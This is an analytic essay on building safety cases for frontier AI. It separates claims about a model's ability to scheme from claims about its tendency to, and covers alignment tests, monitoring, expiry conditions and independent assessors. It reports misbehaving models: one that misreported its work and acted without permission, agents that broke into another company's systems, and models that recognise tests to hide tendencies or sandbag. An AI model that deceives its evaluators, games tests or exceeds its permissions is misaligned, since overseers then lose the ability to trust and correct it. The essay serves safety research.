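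Incidents in actual use provide the best evidence that a tendency exists, because the conditions are real. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures in a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks and that a limited group of its own staff was using. OpenAI calls the failures novel and says its existing pre-release evaluations had not caught them. It explains that persistence gives such a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that tests designed for models that work on shorter tasks may miss them.

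OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's behavior on long tasks, began monitoring whole runs, and gave users more control. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behavior. The model may have acquired the tendency with its new ability to work for longer, or earlier models may have had it but never worked long enough to show it. In either case, the earlier tests could not have supported a claim that the tendency was absent.

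An absence of incidents is much weaker evidence than an incident, since its strength depends on how many people used the model, what they used it for, and whether anyone would have noticed one. It also comes too late to justify the decision to start using the model. Limited internal use is a reasonable compromise because it exposes the model to real work while the developer can still withdraw it. But this is safe only if the worst thing the model could do in those conditions is tolerable.

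### Are alignment assessments weak evidence?

Before releasing a model, developers combine many of these tests into an alignment assessment, which is meant to show whether the model's inclinations are acceptable. A sceptic can argue that a good result is weak evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a model with the harmful tendency would be to pass, and the sceptic has several reasons to think that it would usually pass:

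- The model may recognise the tests. The ability to do so seems to be improving with each generation.
- The tendency may appear only in long or unusual tasks, as in OpenAI's case.
- Developers train models to correct the problems that tests find, and then run similar tests again. The training may remove the behavior in situations like the tests without removing the tendency.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has the tendency. If a model with the tendency would pass their test 80% of the time, and a model without it would always pass, then a pass lowers the probability only to 25.5%. If a model with the tendency would also always pass, because it recognises every test, then a pass leaves the probability at 30%.

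The best reply is that this argument applies to a model that carefully conceals its tendencies, while most misbehavior observed so far was not concealed. Alt's robot controllers often pointed out the danger and went ahead anyway, sometimes while suspecting a test. A model that doesn't hide its tendency will probably reveal it if the tests are varied enough. OpenAI also forecast ordinary misbehavior fairly accurately, which would have been impossible if models behaved completely differently in tests.

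A defender can add that an assessment contains several kinds of evidence. If a model with the tendency has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent checks, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all, and passing all five lowers the probability that it has the tendency from 30% to about 12%. But a model that recognises tests could pass every behavioral check because it knows it is being tested, and five passes would then barely lower the probability below the 25.5% reached after one. A check that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs about being tested is therefore more informative than another behavioral test. The closest available option is to retest the model with its awareness of being tested suppressed, although this isn't yet reliable.

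The reply is persuasive for harms that come from carelessness, excessive obedience or too much initiative, but much less so for scheming, which by definition involves concealment. A developer who relies on an alignment assessment to rule out scheming needs to show that a scheming model would have failed it.

Developers can partly measure how strongly a passed assessment suggests that the tendency is absent. They could train some copies of the model to have the harmful tendency and hide it during tests, then have evaluators assess a mix of copies without knowing which are which. The more of the trained copies the evaluators catch, the stronger the evidence from a pass. In AISI's auditing game, which used a similar approach to study sandbagging, the evaluators misclassified most of the models. The measured catch rate would probably be too high, because models that researchers have trained to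 hide something may be easier to catch than a model that learned to do so by itself.

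## What should the safety case claim instead?

If a safety case depends on a prerequisite that is partly an ability and partly a tendency, the developer can often repair the case by making a separate claim about each. The two claims need separate evidence, and different events could make them false.

### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a company wants to use a model as an agent that maintains its internal software. The developer argues much as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

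1. A model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming.
2. This model solved only three of eleven awareness tasks.
3. So the model lacks the situational awareness to scheme, and it would not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

The third step treats every failure as a missing ability, although nobody had told the model to look for obstacles or change its settings. A rewritten case could make these claims:

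1. *Setting.* The model maintains the software of one company, in tasks of up to eight hours. It keeps no notes from one task to the next, and it has only the tools and permissions listed in the case.
2. *Ability.* The model cannot get a harmful change past the company's reviewers, even when evaluators tell it to, train it to, and give it every fact about the reviews that it could come across in this setting.
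3. *Tendency.* When nobody asks it to, the model does not investigate how the company checks its work beyond what its task requires, and it does not use what it knows to avoid the checks. This remains true as evaluators raise the incentive beyond anything likely in this setting.
4. *Expiry.* Both claims lapse after six months, or earlier if the company or the developer makes any of a list of changes.

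The ability claim no longer mentions situational awareness. The evaluators have given the model the facts and told it to use them, so they are testing only whether it can use them.

| | Ability claim | Tendency claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | Failure when evaluators supply the goal, the facts, the tools and the training | No attempts as evaluators raise the incentives, in replays of real work, or in limited internal use |
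| Defeaters | Better elicitation might have worked; the model held back; the company's systems reveal facts that the evaluators left out | The model recognised the tests; nobody tried the motive that matters; safety training changed its behavior only in situations like the tests |

Scheming requires both the ability and the tendency, so a developer can make a safety case by showing that the model lacks either one. But a developer who has shown only that the model lacks the tendency must delete the words "even if it was misaligned" from the case.

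A developer with evidence that a model lacks both the ability and the tendency should report the smaller of the two chances of being wrong, not their product, unless it can show that the two sets of tests would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that failure under elicitation leaves a 4.1% chance that the model has the ability, and a passed alignment assessment leaves a 25.5% chance that it has the tendency. Multiplying these gives about 1%, but the second figure should be the chance that the model has the tendency *given that it has the ability and the elicitation missed it*. That chance could be higher than 25.5%, because one likely reason for the miss is that the model was hiding its ability, and a model that does so probably has the tendency too. If every model whose ability was missed has the tendency, the risk is still 4.1%.

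For a current frontier model, the ability claim is probably false, since strong elicitation tends to bring out scheming. The developer then has to rely on the tendency claim and say how strong it is. If evaluators see no attempt in 3,000 realistic tasks, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the company runs 20,000 tasks before the claim lapses, that rate could still mean about 20 attempts. Whether 20 attempts are tolerable depends on how much damage a single attempt could do.

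### Changes that end the claim

The list of changes matters because the two claims don't lapse together.

| What changes | Ability claim | Tendency claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Lapses | Lapses |
| The agent starts to keep notes between tasks | Lapses if the notes could contain facts that the evaluators left out | Lapses, because the agent's own notes now shape its situation |
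| Tasks last days instead of hours | Lapses, because the agent has more time to find a way past the reviewers | Lapses, because it meets more obstacles and more opportunities |
| The company rewords the instructions | Stands if the new wording adds no facts or tools | Lapses until evaluators test the new wording |
| The model succeeds once in an elicited test | Lapses | Stands |
| The model tries once, unprompted, and fails | Stands | Lapses |

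The last two rows show why the developer has to record the two kinds of event separately. A failed attempt is weak evidence about skill and could be mistaken for a sign that the model is harmless, but it is direct evidence of the tendency.

Someone also has to notice the changes, and neither the company nor the developer can keep the list alone. The company controls the instructions, the memory and the length of the tasks, while the developer controls the training. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* finds that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently supply one. Without it, a company that turns on an agent's memory cannot know that it has invalidated the developer's argument.

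### What each option costs

An ability claim tested with the tendency supplied covers the widest range of motives. Its main drawback is the work of elicitation, which evaluators have to repeat after most of the changes in the table. They may also have to train a version of the model to evade its reviewers and then keep that version secure. This is also the first claim a developer has to give up as models improve. It remains useful for narrower abilities, such as scheming without leaving any readable trace.

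A developer can argue instead that the model could not cause the harm even if it schemed. The case then does not depend on the model's situational awareness or on what it wants. To test the claim, evaluators tell the agent to do as much damage as it can with its actual permissions and see how far it gets. But the developer has to think of every route to severe harm, and a capable agent with broad permissions will usually have at least one.

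The company can make the claim easier to defend by narrowing the agent's job. An agent that only sorts bug reports can do much less damage than one that can change the code everybody else runs. But the company then gives up most of what it wanted the agent for. For the public release of a model with the hacking skills of OpenAI's Astra, a company can no longer make a general claim of this kind.

The last option is to argue that the tendency is rare or absent. This seems to require the least extra work, since developers already test alignment before a release, and it lets them deploy models capable of harm. But when the harm is severe, the number of test runs needed without a failure grows into the millions, and those runs are weaker evidence if the model can tell tests from real use. The claim also gives no protection if the model's inclinations change.

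External safeguards such as sandboxing and monitoring support a separate argument that does not depend on the model's tendencies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on these safeguards during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

For the software agent, I expect a mixture to work best, with a harm inability claim for as many of its permissions as possible and a tendency claim for the rest.

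The developer can then concentrate its expensive testing on the few actions that could do severe damage, such as changing access-control code.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic was already making a broader kind of claim in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed as of that summer and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for severe risks. Until then, the policy had been applied mainly to misuse by people.

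This conclusion describes what the models are likely to do without claiming that they are unable to do worse, so it avoids the mistake in the original version of the software agent's case. But evidence about either ability or tendency can support it, so a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell what would overturn it. If the risk is low because the models lack some skill, a more skilled successor could raise it, but if it is low because the models behave well, further training could raise it without any gain in skill. Such a report should therefore label each supporting claim as being about ability or tendency.

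Labelling a claim as one about ability or tendency matters most when a developer extends its conclusion to later models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes that Anthropic applied its assessment to future models within a specified scope. Extending an ability claim this way is reasonable if the later model does no better on well-elicited tests, but extending a tendency claim is much riskier.

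Even a well-supported claim about the tendencies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would not have carried over to its immediate successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the newer model did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled its release less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

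METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. Each review has an appendix on how the two reviews differ. METR committed to publishing an updated review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. This is a modest expiry condition, though it concerns changes to the document, not the model.

Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete. It had not collected these for the review, but they informed its impressions of both "capabilities and cheating propensities". The same tests can therefore provide evidence about both if evaluators record how the model succeeded or failed as well as its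 score. But a model's willingness to cheat on a programming task is only weak evidence about whether it would sabotage its developer's work.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

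Much of the evidence that OpenAI asks for concerns tendencies. In thezvi's outline, the part on measuring alignment includes offline tests, backtesting (checking against past cases), worst-case stress tests, and tracking whether models game their evaluations. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should also limit how often a model can recognise that it is being tested before its training run is blocked. This defeater would then have a numerical threshold, and good test results would not be enough for a model to continue training if it recognised its tests too often.

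According to 卜's Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also wants another member of the team to write a dissent report that looks for defeaters in the safety case, and the people responsible for the training run have to respond. Each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem emerges that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw. This goes further than an expiry date, because a discovery can end the argument even if the model hasn't changed.

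The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. This limit makes sense because training and deployment are different settings, and a developer would need to write a separate safety case for deployment.

thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is about enumeration, meaning the practice of listing risks and answering each in turn. The same worry applies to the expiry conditions above, because a developer may leave out the change that turns out to matter. He also wants OpenAI to treat an intention or attempt to misbehave as an incident even when something prevents it or the model abandons it. That would be the right rule for a tendency claim, which a single failed attempt can overturn.

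By December, OpenAI had described its evidence about tendencies in more detail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) names three sources: fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors deliberately try to provoke misbehavior. These support different claims:

- Fixed tests let a developer compare one model with the next and notice that a tendency has become stronger. They cover only known problems in chosen environments.
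- Monitoring of real use can provide a rate for the conditions in which people actually use the model.
- Audits can show that a tendency exists. According to a Ukrainian news article, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, their results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use.

A developer should therefore not put an audit's success rate into a formula for deployment risk. In the rewritten case, an audit is part of the search for defeaters. If skilled auditors with good access find nothing, the tendency claim is stronger, but estimating how rare the behavior is requires monitoring or realistic replays.

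### Assessors inside the company

A claim about a model's tendencies needs fresh evidence as the model, its tools and its work change, and outsiders who test the model once before release cannot provide it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give independent evaluators access comparable to that of their own employees, usually in the company's offices. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such assessors in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to a continuing arrangement.

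Outside testing is already common, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that most outside evaluators have only queried a model through an external interface. These evaluators don't see what the company's agents do at work, where a tendency that depends on long tasks or real obstacles would appear.

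Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors whose work includes evaluating model alignment. The assessors would check for behavior such as deception and reward hacking throughout a model's life, and would judge whether current alignment methods are likely to keep working on more capable models. They would work continuously, follow up serious incidents and major changes, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavorable findings, and the assessors would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

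For the software agent, such an assessor could check whether the company had lengthened the tasks or turned on the agent's memory, and read the records of real work for unprompted attempts to get around the reviewers. If the assessor found either, the developer would have to stop relying on the claim immediately, without waiting for its next scheduled review.

The two assessments so far have been much smaller than this. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often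 unreliable. Neither assessment measured a tendency over time, so it is still uncertain how well embedded assessors would do that.

Access also has drawbacks for the developer, since assessors may see trade secrets, uncover things that damage the company's reputation, and take up employees' time. Charnock and colleagues think contracts and supervision can manage these problems, as they do in banking and nuclear power. The assessors' independence also depends on the terms of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the participating companies could not veto the published report. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

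Employee-like access also doesn't remove the statistical difficulty. An assessor who reads every record from a year of work still can't rule out a behavior that occurs once in a million tasks, or one that appears only in a kind of task the company hasn't yet given the agent. The assessor does add evidence from real conditions, and may notice a change before reliance on the old claim causes harm.

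### When the simple argument is enough

The rewritten case is longer than the original three lines, takes more work to maintain and has more places for mistakes. A simple inability argument is easy for a board or a regulator to follow, and a reviewer can check it with little effort by running the same tasks and comparing the scores with the threshold. These advantages matter when a decision is urgent, and a developer should not give them up without a reason.

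A safety case doesn't need to replace the simple inability argument when a person supplies the motive, as in a cyberattack or when a user wants instructions for making a weapon. The simple argument is also good enough for a weak model that fails by a wide margin even when evaluators supply the goal, the facts and the tools. Saying that a small translation model "cannot scheme" may go slightly beyond what its tests establish, but the difference is unlikely to affect any decision.

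*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods", meaning simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. It asks developers to look for the simplifications in a safety case and justify each one. For the translation model, one sentence about the size of the margin would be enough justification. For a frontier agent with access to a company's code, "the model lacks situational awareness" is also a simplification, but it leaves out what the decision depends on.

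A developer can run the elicited tests first to find out which situation it is in. If the model fails them all by a wide margin, the developer can make the simple argument and repeat the tests when the model changes. If the model succeeds even occasionally, the developer needs evidence about the tendency and should start collecting it well before release.
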